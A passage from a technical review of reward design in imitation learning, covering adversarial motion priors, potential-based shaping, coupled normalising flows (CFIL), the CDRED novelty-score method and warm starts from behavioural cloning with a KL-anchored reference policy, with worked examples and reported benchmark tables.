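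*Flow-Matched Motion Priors* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests a distant start most directly. The researchers trained a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid to walk from a single recording, without any reward for speed. Episodes began in recorded states in one condition and in the robot's default pose in the other, which the researchers chose to be far from the demonstrations.

Before every policy update, the method uses optimal transport to match the learner's recent motion to the demonstrations. It then trains a network to score motion higher near the matched demonstrations and lower near what the learner already does. Some training points lie on straight lines between the learner's motion and its matches, so the network has data in the gap. The method then subtracts the median from the scores, divides by their interquartile range and squashes the result, so that any clear difference in score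 within the batch produces a usable difference in reward.

| Reward | Speed from recorded states (m/s) | Speed from default pose (m/s) | Leg movement from default pose (demonstrator = 1) | Falls from default pose (of 1,024 episodes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.73 | 0.34 | 0.75 | 129 |
| Without training points in the gap | 0.57 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 243 |
| AMP | 0.48 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Distance to an averaged target | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0 |

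AMP learned to walk when it started from recorded states, but it only stood still when it started from the default pose. It never fell, so a plot of episode length would have hidden the failure. The last row shows that a transport distance alone isn't enough. That reward averages all the demonstrated frames that match the learner's motion. Those frames came from different phases of the stride, so averaging them cancelled about 90% of the leg velocity in the target.

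Zou and colleagues trained each method with only one random seed, and they don't claim that an overconfident discriminator fully explains AMP's failure. The length of training may also matter, since their own method reached only 0.005 m/s after 30 million steps and was still improving when training ended at 50 million.

### Adding a task or tracking reward

If the imitation reward has no slope, a second reward may supply one. Escontrela, Peng and colleagues trained a four-legged robot on a task reward weighted 0.35 and an AMP reward weighted 0.65, using 4.5 seconds of motion from a German Shepherd (*Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions*, 2022). The task reward depends on how closely the robot follows a commanded velocity, so it can differ between attempts even when the clipped AMP reward is zero.

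With the task reward alone, the robot learned to move by vibrating its legs at high speed. A second reward therefore needs a slope that leads towards the demonstrations. If the imitation reward stays flat for long, the robot may settle into a gait that no dog uses.

A tracking reward compares the learner with a particular frame of the reference motion. It gives precise guidance near the reference, but it usually flattens out when the error is large. *Generalized Animal Imitator* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses a joint-tracking term of $\exp(-5\sum_j \Delta_j^2)$, where $\Delta_j$ is the error of joint $j$ in radians. If twelve joints are each half a radian off, this term is about 0.0000003. The paper therefore adds an adversarial reward to guide the early stages and relies on tracking for fine corrections.

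The combined reward had a joint error of 0.08, compared with 0.25 for tracking alone and 0.17 for GAIL. Scheduling the tracking term's weight according to the adversarial reward made little difference. In the same comparison, WASABI's episodes lasted 23 steps on average, compared with 55 for GAIL and 167 for the combined reward, so WASABI's critic doesn't always do better than an ordinary discriminator.

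Yang and colleagues rely on an adversarial reward at the start of training, which seems to conflict with the evidence that discriminators become overconfident early on. The difference is probably due to their starting each episode in a random frame of the reference motions.

Li and colleagues note in their survey that dense tracking rewards also make it hard for the finished policy to depart from the reference when a task requires it.

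### Potential-based shaping

Extra rewards can change which behaviour is best. Suppose the arm earns 1 for grasping the cup, which ends the episode, and a designer adds 0.1 for every step the hand spends near it. Hovering beside the cup for a hundred steps then earns 10, so the best policy never grasps it.

Ng, Harada and Russell found a form of bonus in 1999 that avoids this. The designer chooses a potential $\Phi(s)$, a guess at how promising each state is, such as minus the distance to the cup. A step from $s$ to $s'$ then earns the bonus

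$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Over an episode of $T$ steps, each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

If the potential of every terminal state is zero, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. This term depends only on the start state, so it shifts every policy's return from that state by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that single steps around a loop can still earn positive bonuses, but going round it cannot raise the total. The 1999 theorem also shows that no other bonus based on state transitions is guaranteed to preserve the best policy in every environment.

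*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) states that the potential can even change during training, and uses this to keep improving the potential. However, the potential must still be zero when an episode ends. If a time limit stops the arm in a state with a non-zero potential and the code leaves that potential in the sum, the arm also earns a reward for where it stops.

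The guarantee has a drawback when gradients vanish, because the bonus changes the expected return only by a constant and so leaves the exact policy gradient unchanged. A gradient of $10^{-10}$ stays at $10^{-10}$. In the worked example, the episode ends after one decision, so the bonus is the same for every $x$ and has no effect.

Shaping can still help a practical algorithm. It shifts the return from each later step by $-\Phi(s_t)$, so a well-chosen potential acts as a baseline and reduces noise. It can help more with methods that look only a few steps ahead and estimate the rest with a learned value function. *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning* (2019) restates the result that the ideal potential is the optimal value of each state. With that potential, the best action is the one with the highest immediate shaped reward. PPO falls between these short-horizon methods and those that use the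 full return, because its usual advantage estimate gives less weight to later steps. The shaping bonus steers PPO's updates until the value function learns to cancel it.

The other changes to the reward lack this guarantee. Even removing the exponential can change which of two policies scores higher. Suppose policy A imitates perfectly for nine steps and has an error of 10 on the tenth, while policy B has an error of 0.5 on all ten. With $\exp(-L)$, A scores 9.0 and B scores 6.1. With $-L$, A scores −10 and B scores −5. Both rewards have the same best policy if the learner can reduce the error to zero everywhere, but a robot whose body differs from the demonstrator's may not be able to.

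A wide bump can peak between two groups of demonstrations, though narrowing it later corrects this. With a transport distance, the choice of distance determines which compromise is best when exact imitation is impossible. A task reward usually changes the goal outright. When Diwan and colleagues added a reward for forward movement to NEAR at a fixed noise level, the pose error in running fell from 0.62 to 0.57 metres, but the humanoid ran at 4.8 m/s, compared with the demonstrator's 3.6 m/s.

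Rewriting an arbitrary reward in potential form does not by itself recover the guarantee. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes a 2015 method that did this and a later proof that the conversion can change the best policy. The researchers who proved this proposed reducing the extra reward to zero by the end of training.

### Distances that point through walls

All of these methods assume that getting closer to the demonstrations is progress. Diwan and colleagues illustrate NEAR with a small two-dimensional task in which the demonstrator reaches a target by an L-shaped route instead of a straight line. The learner starts at the top of the L, and NEAR's reward is high along the whole route, so the learner can reach the target by following the reward.

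If the learner starts in a dead end beside the L, a thin wall separates it from the route, and the way round is fifteen metres long. A reward based on distance is highest when the learner presses against the wall, and the first step of the detour lowers it. Widening the bump doesn't change the direction of the slope, and leaving the distance unsquashed only makes the slope steeper. Optimal transport with straight-line distances also matches the learner to points on the other side of the wall, and the straight training paths of Zou and colleagues would run through the wall.

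With potential-based shaping, the best policy would still take the detour, but a potential based on straight-line distance would discourage a short-sighted learner from trying it. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the choice of potential affects the speed of learning but not the best policy. A potential based on the length of the walkable route would lead the learner around the wall, but computing it requires a map or a lot of experience.

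Physical robots face a similar obstacle. A robot halfway through a backflip is upside down in the air, and an attempt that stops there is worse than standing still. The WASABI paper acknowledges that even a good measure of distance to a hand-carried reference motion may not show how close the robot is to a motion it can perform.

The direction of movement can also be ambiguous. Diwan and colleagues found that learners tended to get stuck in mediocre behaviour when the recordings contained the same transitions forwards and backwards. If a demonstrator walks a corridor both ways, a reward for single transitions gives the learner as much for stepping back and forth in place as for reaching the end.

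A learned distance can remove some of these traps. For a door-opening task with camera images, Dadashi and colleagues trained a network on 25 human demonstrations to place frames from the same stage of the task close together. Distance in this space reflects progress better than pixel distance does, and PWIL consistently learned to open the door. But the network was trained only on demonstration frames, so its distances are least reliable when the learner's camera shows something absent from those frames.

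## Estimating the demonstrator's and the learner's behaviour together

A reward built only from demonstrations does not depend on where the learner currently is. Coupled estimation also models the learner's behaviour and rewards steps that are more typical of the demonstrator than of the learner.

### The log ratio as a reward

Let $p_E(s,a)$ be the demonstrator's visitation distribution and $p_\pi(s,a)$ the learner's. The reverse KL divergence averages the log of their ratio over the learner's behaviour:

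$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\pi \,\|\, p_E) = \mathbb{E}_{p_\pi}\big[\log p_\pi(s,a) - \log p_E(s,a)\big].$$

Minimising it is the same as maximising the average of the reward

$$r(s,a) = \log p_E(s,a) - \log p_\pi(s,a).$$

This reward changes with the policy, but a policy gradient that treats it as fixed still equals the gradient of the divergence. Differentiating the $\log p_\pi$ inside the average adds only the average score, which is zero.

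In the worked example, the demonstrations are centred at 0 and both standard deviations are 0.5, so the reward is $2m^2 - 4mx$. The gradient for $m$ has the same size as the slope of the KL divergence, $4m$, so with exact densities the log ratio does not go flat when the learner starts far from the demonstrations.

Using the demonstrator's log density alone as the reward would pull $m$ towards 0 just as hard. But if training could also change the learner's standard deviation $s$, the average reward would be $-2(m^2 + s^2)$ plus a constant, which is highest when $m$ and $s$ are both 0, so the best learner would have no variation. Subtracting $\log p_\pi$ from the reward moves the best value of $s$ to 0.5, which matches the demonstrator.

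The log ratio is only valid near the policy that produced it. At $m = 3$ it is $18 - 12x$, which rises from 18 at the demonstrations to 78 at $x = -5$, so a learner that optimised it fully before recomputing it would go far past the target. Arenz and Neumann (2020), in *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods*, add a penalty for moving away from the previous policy. With one decision per episode, the reward minus this penalty equals the negative divergence from the demonstrator for any new policy, however different from the previous one. For longer tasks they optimise an upper bound on the divergence, and they prove that even large updates improve the policy if the ratio is estimated perfectly.

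### Why two separate estimates fail

The log ratio can be estimated by fitting one density to the demonstrations and another to the learner's steps, then subtracting their logarithms. Normalising flows are useful here because they output exact log densities, but the reward is computed on the learner's own steps, where the demonstrator's flow had no training data.

Suppose someone fits a normal distribution to a few demonstrations in the worked example and gets a standard deviation of 0.4 instead of 0.5. The fitted log density is wrong by 0.06 at $x = 0.5$, among the data, and by 10 at $x = 3$, where the learner is. A normal density always falls with distance from its centre, so this error doesn't reverse the slope. A flow is far more flexible, and its log density at $x = 3$ could slope either way.

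The learner's flow has the same weakness on the demonstrations, and also on new steps whenever the policy changes. Freund and colleagues conclude that each flow's values mean little on the other's data unless the two flows are linked.

Arenz and Neumann give a more general reason to estimate the ratio directly. Estimating both densities is a harder problem than necessary, because they determine the ratio but can't be recovered from it. A classifier trained on equal numbers of steps from the learner and the demonstrator estimates the ratio directly, since its ideal logit is the log ratio. They add that the ratio is hard to approximate in high dimensions, especially where neither the learner nor the demonstrator goes.

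### Coupled flows

Coupled flow imitation learning (CFIL), the method that Freund and colleagues propose, trains both flows on both sets of data. It uses a bound by Donsker and Varadhan, which holds for any function $x(s,a)$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\pi \,\|\, p_E) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{p_\pi}[x] - \log \mathbb{E}_{p_E}[e^{x}].$$

The gap between the two sides is the KL divergence from $p_\pi$ to the density proportional to $p_E\,e^{x}$. The two densities are equal, and the bound is tight, when $x = \log (p_\pi / p_E) + C$ for any constant $C$. Since $x$ is then this log ratio up to a constant, $-x$ can serve as the reward.

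CFIL writes $x$ as the difference between the log-densities of two flows, $\log p_\psi - \log q_\phi$, where $p_\psi$ stands for the learner and $q_\phi$ for the demonstrator. Training to raise the bound increases $x$ on the learner's steps and decreases it on the demonstrated ones. The demonstrator's flow therefore also trains on the learner's steps and can lower its density there.

The bound doesn't settle how low that density should be. If the two sets of steps don't overlap, $x$ can keep rising on one and falling on the other without limit. Freund and colleagues therefore squash the difference and use

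$$x = 6\tanh\!\left(\frac{\log p_\psi - \log q_\phi}{15}\right).$$

This keeps $x$ between −6 and 6, so the estimated divergence cannot exceed 12.

Training alternates between the policy and the flows. The policy learns with soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm. After every 1,000 environment steps, the flows get ten updates, each on 100 demonstrated steps and 100 of the learner's. The learner's steps come from a store of its past experience, so in practice $p_\pi$ is an average over the learner's earlier policies. In the main experiments, the flows also train on noisy inputs and with an extra loss that fits each flow to its own data.

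With one demonstration per task, CFIL reached about the demonstrator's level on five simulated bodies. Neither Discriminator-Actor-Critic nor ValueDICE, another method based on the Donsker–Varadhan bound, did so on all five. Both were faster than CFIL on the tasks they learned, ValueDICE by a wide margin. CFIL also worked with the same settings when the demonstrations did not include actions.

### What the ablation shows

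Freund and colleagues removed one part of CFIL at a time and trained each version five times on each body, 25 runs in all. In the table, a score of 1 is the demonstrator's level. The network and density variants are shown without input noise, because adding it made little difference to their averages.

| Version | HalfCheetah | Walker2d | Ant | Hopper | Humanoid | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
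| CFIL | 1.12 | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.012 |
| Ordinary network for $x$ | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.196 |
| Independent flows | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.158 |
| Independent flows, no squashing | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.090 |
| Demonstrator's density alone | −0.05 | 0.03 | −0.27 | 0.01 | 0.02 | −0.051 |
| Coupled flows, no squashing | −0.06 | 0.00 | −0.41 | 0.00 | 0.01 | −0.091 |

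The ordinary network fails even though it trains on both sets of data with the same bound, so joint training is not enough by itself. Without overlap, the bound only requires $x$ to be high on the learner's steps and low on the demonstrations. It hardly constrains how $x$ differs among the learner's own attempts, so those differences have to come from the form of the model. CFIL's single-layer flow probably changes more smoothly between the two sets than an ordinary network does, though the ablation doesn't test this directly.

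Most of the independent flows' average comes from HalfCheetah. It is the only one of the five tasks whose episodes can't end early, so the learner can't escape a strongly negative reward by falling over. Early termination can't fully explain the failures on the other tasks, because CFIL's reward is also likely to be negative early in training.

The result for the demonstrator's density alone conflicts with that of an earlier method, NDI (Kim and colleagues, 2021), which fits that density first and then keeps it fixed. NDI adds a term that rewards varied behaviour, but Freund and colleagues point out that NDI did just as well without it. They also note that NDI needs about ten times as many environment steps as CFIL, so training length may account for some of the difference.

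Removing the squashing hurt CFIL the most. CFIL's flows keep training during reinforcement learning, so without a cap they can go on separating the two sets of data and the rewards can grow without limit. Removing RED's exponential can restore a lost slope without this risk, because RED's predictor stays fixed during reinforcement learning.

### The squashed ratio can go flat too

The function $6\tanh(x/15)$ is nearly linear for small inputs and nearly constant for large ones. If the true log ratio is 90 for one attempt and 100 for another, their rewards differ by about 0.00005. Log ratios of this size are easy to reach in high dimensions. The log ratios of independent variables add, so a hundred variables that contribute 1 each give a total of 100.

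The table applies the squashing to the exact log ratio in the worked example.

| Learner's mean $m$ | Gradient, exact log ratio | Gradient after squashing |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 20 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 40 | 6 × 10⁻⁹ |

At $m = 5$ the squashed ratio still gives a far larger gradient than the bump reward of width 0.5, whose gradient there was $10^{-10}$. At $m = 10$ the squashed ratio's gradient nearly vanishes too.

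In CFIL the squashing also slows the flows' own training. Once the difference between the flows is large, the bound barely responds to further changes, so training on it does little to push the attempts deeper into the flat region. The extra loss that fits each flow to its own data doesn't pass through the squashing, so it can still increase the difference. The flows also get only ten small updates per 1,000 steps, which gives them little time to become overconfident. The squashing and the limited updates may help explain how CFIL learned from a random start, but neither guarantees a slope for a learner that starts further away.

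The settings don't suit every dataset either. When Freund and colleagues kept only every 10th to 100th step of the demonstration, they changed the squashing to $3\tanh(x/10)$ and dropped the extra loss except on HalfCheetah, where it was still needed. CFIL could still recover the demonstrator's behaviour from ten state-action pairs, although some runs on HalfCheetah crashed.

### Two novelty scores

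Coupled distributional random expert distillation (CDRED), which Li and colleagues proposed in 2025, replaces the two densities with two novelty scores. They developed it because RED may struggle when the learner starts far from the demonstrator. Like RED, CDRED trains predictors to reproduce frozen random networks. It works inside a world model, a set of networks that encode each state as a list of numbers (its latent representation) and predict how an action changes that list. The reward takes four steps:

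1. Create five random networks and freeze them. Each turns a latent state and an action into 64 numbers.
2. Train one predictor on the demonstrations and another on the learner's stored steps. At each update, pick one of the five networks at random as the target for both.
3. For any new step, compare each predictor's output $f$ with the average output $\mu$ of the five networks. This gives a demonstrator novelty score $b_E$ and a learner novelty score $b_\pi$. A high score means that the predictor has seen little data like this.
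4. Pay the learner

$$R = \zeta\, g(-\sigma b_E) - (1-\zeta)\, g(-\sigma b_\pi).$$

Here $\sigma$ sets the scale, $\zeta$ balances the two scores, and $g$ is an increasing function. Li and colleagues use $\zeta = 0.8$ and $g(x) = x$, so the formula simplifies to

$$R = \sigma\,(0.2\, b_\pi - 0.8\, b_E).$$

The linear $g$ removes the exponential that makes RED's reward flat at large errors. CDRED combines two remedies, a linear reward and a model of the learner, so a comparison with the original RED can't separate their effects.

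### Correcting for how often a step occurs

A predictor's error soon becomes tiny on steps it has seen repeatedly, so the error alone can't distinguish a common step from a fairly rare one. CDRED uses a correction that Yang, Tao and colleagues (2024) developed in *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation* to reward agents for visiting unfamiliar states.

The correction relies on the random choice of target. If a step has occurred $n$ times, the best prediction $f$ is the average of $n$ random draws from the frozen networks' outputs. For a single output number, let $B_2$ be the average of its square across the frozen networks. The draws then have mean $\mu$ and variance $B_2 - \mu^2$, and the variance of $f$ is $n$ times smaller. It follows that

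$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{f^2 - \mu^2}{B_2 - \mu^2}\right] = \frac{1}{n}.$$

The novelty score combines the squared distance from the average with the square root of this estimate:

$$b = 0.9\,\|f - \mu\|^2 + 0.1\sqrt{\frac{f^2 - \mu^2}{B_2 - \mu^2}}.$$

The estimate is right on average but noisy for rare steps. Suppose there are only two frozen networks, with outputs 1 and 3, so $\mu = 2$ and the variance is 1. After one visit, $f$ is either 1 or 3, and the estimate of $1/n$ is either −3 or 5. These average to the correct value of 1, but −3 has no real square root, so an implementation needs a rule for negative estimates. Replacing $f^2 - \mu^2$ with $(f-\mu)^2$ would give the same average without negative values, and in this example it would give 1 in both cases.

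Yang and colleagues acknowledge the high variance at low counts and rely on the squared distance there. In their experiments, the two terms began at about the same size, but the squared distance became about a hundred times smaller, so the count term could dominate later in training even with fixed weights.

When training repeats over a fixed set of demonstrations, each pass draws a new random target for the same step, so $n$ no longer equals the number of recorded visits. Common steps still get more draws than rare ones, so the score can rank steps by how common they are.

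### A reward that is not quite a ratio

When the learner matches the demonstrator perfectly, the log ratio is 0 everywhere and gives the learner no signal to change. CDRED's reward behaves differently because it weights the demonstrator's score four times as heavily as the learner's.

Suppose the demonstrator spends 90 steps in state A and 10 in state B, the learner can choose freely between them, and the count term determines the scores. With the common scale left out, a state that the demonstrator visits $n_E$ times and the learner $n_\pi$ times earns

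$$\frac{0.2}{\sqrt{n_\pi}} - \frac{0.8}{\sqrt{n_E}}.$$

A learner that matches the demonstrator's 90 visits to A and 10 to B earns −0.06 per step in A and −0.19 in B, so it shifts towards A. The rewards become equal only when it spends about 1% of its time in B instead of 10%. Setting $\zeta$ to 0.5 would make the rewards equal at the demonstrator's frequencies.

This bias towards common behaviour may do no harm in a task such as closing a box. It matters if the aim is to reproduce the demonstrator's full range of behaviour, and the bias wouldn't show up in a success rate.

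### When the demonstrator's score is flat

Far from the demonstrations, $b_E$ may be nearly the same for all of the learner's attempts. Suppose it is exactly 2 everywhere the arm now goes, with $\sigma = 1$. The arm has mostly moved left, so its own novelty score is 0.2 on the left and 1.0 on the right. The rewards are

$$R_{\text{left}} = 0.2 \times 0.2 - 0.8 \times 2 = -1.56, \qquad R_{\text{right}} = 0.2 \times 1.0 - 0.8 \times 2 = -1.40.$$

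The arm therefore moves right, but it would do the same if the cup were on the left. Only $b_\pi$ varies, so the reward encourages exploration but does not guide the arm toward the demonstrator's behaviour. As the arm spends time on the right, its novelty score there falls to 0.2, and the two rewards become equal again.

A small slope in $b_E$ can change the outcome. If the demonstrator's score is 1.9 on the left, the reward there is −1.48. At first the arm still moves right, where the reward is −1.40. Once the right side is familiar, its reward falls to −1.56 and the arm turns back towards the demonstrations. Li and colleagues describe the same progression, in which the learner's novelty drives exploration early and the demonstrator's score takes over later. At $\zeta = 0.8$, though, the learner's novelty dominates only while it varies more than four times as much as the demonstrator's score.

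Exploration helps if it brings the learner to a region where $b_E$ varies before time runs out. The arm in front of the cup would need nearly six days of random motion to match a recorded pose, and even an ideal explorer that never repeated itself would need almost three days on average. The log ratio has the same limitation, because if the demonstrator's estimated density is constant over the learner's attempts, only $-\log p_\pi$ still varies, and it rewards anything the learner rarely does.

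Even a novelty score that varies can be hard for a policy to optimise. *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2023) used such a score as a penalty to keep a policy close to recorded data. Of the designs tested for the frozen network, only FiLM let the policy reduce the penalty to the level of the recorded actions and clone the recorded behaviour. CDRED may be less exposed to this problem because it also uses a planner, which compares sampled action sequences without differentiating the reward.

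### CDRED's results

Li and colleagues tested CDRED on six tasks from Meta-World, a benchmark in which a simulated robot arm handles objects. Each method received 100 demonstrations per task from a trained program, and the table gives success rates averaged over three training runs. IQ-Learn and IQ-MPC both use a value function in place of a discriminator, but only IQ-MPC has a world model and a planner.

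| Task | Cloning | IQ-Learn | CFIL | IQ-MPC | CDRED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box Close | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| Bin Picking | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.01 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| Reach Wall | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.98 |
| Stick Pull | 0.02 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.92 |
| Stick Push | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.23 | 0.94 |
| Soccer | 0.04 | 0.73 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.81 |

CDRED and IQ-MPC performed about equally on three of six tasks in DMControl, a set of simulated bodies. On the other three, CDRED was more stable or reached a better policy.

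Several ablations examine parts of the method:

- **Coupling.** Without the learner's novelty score, learning was slower on simple tasks and ended at a lower level on complex ones. This supports the coupling itself, as distinct from the linear $g$.
- **Balance.** On Humanoid Walk, a smaller $\zeta$ could speed up early learning, but if it was too small the learner failed. This fits the account of exploration, since a learner that only seeks novelty has no reason to settle on the demonstrator's behaviour.
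- **Function $g$.** The exponential and linear versions did about equally well on a low-dimensional task. On Dog Stand, which has 223 state variables and 38 actions, the exponential version was unstable and ended below the linear one.
- **Latent space.** A reward computed from raw observations was slightly worse in a low-dimensional task and failed completely in a high-dimensional one.

The last result suggests that CDRED depends heavily on its encoder. The world model trains the encoder to predict the next latent state and future rewards, so distances between latent states may reflect the task better than distances between raw observations. CDRED also reached the demonstrator's level with only five demonstrations on Bin Picking and on Cheetah Run.

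### The conflicting results for CFIL

CFIL reached the demonstrator's level with one demonstration in its own tests, yet scored between 0.00 and 0.01 with 100 demonstrations in CDRED's. Freund and colleagues tested it on running and walking bodies, whereas CDRED's Meta-World tasks require an arm to manipulate objects. But near-zero scores on all six of these tasks, including one where plain cloning reached 0.58, suggest more than a modest loss of performance on harder problems.

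Li and colleagues attribute the failure to the difficulty of training flows. The survey *Deep Generative Models for Offline Policy Learning* (2024) says nearly the opposite, that exact density estimates from flows lead to much better stability and performance. It also describes IL-flOw, a related method that learns its reward separately from the policy to avoid the alternating optimisation. Freund and colleagues note that IL-flOw needs dozens of demonstrations.

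CDRED and CFIL differ in many ways besides the reward, including the world model and its planner. The planner in IQ-MPC, which works like CDRED's, samples 512 action sequences at a time and keeps the best 64. That selection depends on the order of the predicted returns, not on how much they differ, so such a planner can use a slope too small for an ordinary policy update, as long as noise doesn't hide it.

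The Meta-World results show that a world model and planner aren't sufficient. IQ-MPC has both but averages 0.35 over the six tasks, compared with 0.68 for IQ-Learn, which has neither. CDRED averages 0.93, and comparing it with IQ-MPC is the best available test of CDRED's reward because the two methods share most of their other components. The comparison isn't exact, since they also train their value functions differently.

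CDRED also uses the demonstrations outside the reward. It trains its encoder, value function and policy on a mixture of demonstrated and learner steps, so its value function can learn that demonstrated states are valuable before the learner reaches any of them. SQIL and PWIL benefit from demonstrated steps in the same way. In CFIL, the demonstrations train only the flows, while the policy and its value function train only on the learner's own experience. CFIL is the only method in the Meta-World table that doesn't train its policy or value function directly on demonstrated steps, and the only one that fails on every task. This difference may explain part of the other methods' advantage over CFIL, but no experiment measures how much.

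The demonstrations may also favour CDRED. They came from TD-MPC2, a reinforcement learning program with a world model and planner very similar to CDRED's, so TD-MPC2's behaviour may be easier for CDRED to reproduce than for a SAC policy.

*Reward-free World Models for Online Imitation Learning* (Li, Huang and Su, 2024), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, provides more evidence. It introduced IQ-MPC and compared it with CFIL on a simulated muscle-driven hand.

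| Task | IQ-Learn | CFIL | IQ-MPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key Turn | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.87 |
| Object Hold | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.96 |
| Pen Twirl | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.73 |

The Key Turn result shows that these researchers could get CFIL to learn. IQ-Learn also failed on the other two tasks, so CFIL's scores there aren't evidence of a fault specific to flows. On Pen Twirl, however, CFIL could not continue training after 20,000 steps, and its plotted curve is a straight line from that point. This looks more like a numerical breakdown than slow learning from a flat reward.

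The 2024 paper isn't an independent replication of the CDRED comparison. Both papers also report the same CFIL scores on two tasks in ManiSkill2, another robot benchmark (0.00 for picking up a cube and 0.01 for lifting one), so those results probably come from the same runs.

Two experiments would help explain the conflict. One would use CFIL's reward in CDRED's world model and include demonstrated steps in the policy and value updates. The other would train a SAC policy on CDRED's reward using only the learner's steps. Logging the flows' outputs on Meta-World would show whether CFIL fails because its squashed reward is flat or because its flows break down.

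## Starting from a cloned policy or a reference model

A warm start moves the learner to a region where the reward already varies, without changing the reward. The usual method is to clone the demonstrations first, as RED needed on HalfCheetah and Ant. Cloning can make progress where the policy gradient can't, because it doesn't require the learner to find the demonstrator's actions first.

### Why cloning still has a gradient

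Suppose a softmax policy gives the demonstrated action a probability $p$, and only that action earns a reward of 1. As in the classifier comparison by Razin and colleagues, the expected reward $p$ and cloning's objective $\log p$ have very different slopes. With respect to the action's logit $z$, they are

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial z} = p(1-p), \qquad \frac{\partial \log p}{\partial z} = 1-p.$$

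At $p = 10^{-6}$, the slope is about $10^{-6}$ for training on the reward and about 1 for cloning. With a step size of 1, exact gradients and the other logits fixed, raising $p$ to one half takes about a million updates when training on the reward and about 15 when cloning.

The learner draws the demonstrated action with probability $p$. When it does, the policy gradient pushes that action's logit up by $1-p$, as cloning does. Any other draw receives no reward. Cloning makes this update every time because the dataset always supplies the demonstrated action.

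The difference between the reward gradient and the cloning gradient is larger for long answers. If a language model gives each of the hundred tokens in a demonstrated answer a probability of one half, it will write that exact answer about once in $10^{30}$ attempts. A reward for the exact answer therefore has a gradient of about $10^{-30}$. Cloning adds up the log-probabilities of the tokens, so each token contributes its own gradient of 0.5 with respect to its logit.

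The same holds for continuous actions. In the worked example with a normal distribution, cloning gives the learner's mean the same gradient as the KL divergence, and this gradient is larger the further the learner starts from the demonstrator.

### The procedure

A warm start for reward-based training has four steps:

1. Clone the demonstrator and save a copy of the policy at regular intervals.
2. Run each saved copy several times from the same start states or prompts. Keep one that sometimes succeeds and whose attempts still earn different rewards.
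3. Hold that policy fixed and fit the critic, a network that estimates future reward. If the reward comes from a discriminator, fit that too.
4. Train the policy on the reward, with a penalty for moving away from a frozen copy of the clone, which serves as the reference model. If there is a discriminator, keep training it.

The objective in the last step is

$$\max_\pi \;\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

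where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

The clone with the lowest prediction error isn't necessarily the best starting point for later training. *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which language models with low cloning loss could end up with worse results after later training because they had become overconfident. A clone that makes almost the same attempt every time also earns almost the same reward, so too much cloning can bring back the flat reward.

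The third step protects the clone from an untrained critic. In methods such as SAC, the policy moves towards the actions that the critic scores highest. A new critic's scores depend on its random initial weights, so the first updates can undo the cloning before the critic has learned anything. PPO is less exposed because it uses the critic mainly as a baseline, but a bad baseline adds noise. If the clone's returns lie between 95 and 105 and the critic predicts 0, every attempt gets a weight near 100, instead of between −5 and 5 with a good critic. Each update then mostly reinforces whatever the batch contained, unless the code also subtracts the batch average. The critic should train on the clone's own runs, since the demonstrations contain few mistakes to learn from. GRPO has no critic because it uses the group's mean reward as the baseline.

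A discriminator needs only brief training, because long training against a fixed policy can make it overconfident, as it did in Diwan and colleagues' humanoid experiments.

### Actions the clone never learned

Cloning can also remove behaviour that the learner will need later. Suppose the operator reaches round the left side of an obstacle 5% of the time. A set of twenty recordings has a 36% chance of containing no such reach. If it contains none, a clone that copies the recorded frequencies gives left-side reaches a probability of zero, and reinforcement learning that samples only from the clone will never produce one.

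Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that this can make the demonstrator's performance permanently unattainable. For any shortfall $\epsilon$ up to 1/8, they construct two tasks and a demonstrator such that, with fewer than $1/(20\epsilon)$ demonstrations, there is at least a 50% chance that no policy within the clone's support comes within $\epsilon$ of the demonstrator's performance. For $\epsilon = 0.001$, the threshold is 50 demonstrations. No number of runs of the clone is enough to learn a near-optimal policy for both tasks.

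The paper proposes training a policy that reflects uncertainty about what the demonstrator would do. If every demonstrator policy is equally likely beforehand, averaging over the policies that remain possible is the same as adding one imaginary observation of each action. In a state with four actions and 20 recorded visits, an action that never occurred gets a probability of 1/24, or about 4%. After 2,000 visits, it gets 0.05%. The policy's actions therefore vary most in states with little data. The paper proves that such a policy covers the demonstrator's actions while initially performing no worse than an ordinary clone. It also reports significantly better results after reinforcement learning on simulated and real robot arms.

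The problem is milder for a softmax network, which never outputs an exact zero. An action with a probability of one in a million is still available, but its probability recovers very slowly because the slope $p(1-p)$ is tiny.

### How far the anchor lets the learner go

The KL penalty limits how much the reward can change the policy. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, derives the standard solution to the objective above:

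$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, this multiplies the odds of success by $e^{1/\beta}$. The table gives the success rate that maximizes expected reward minus the penalty.

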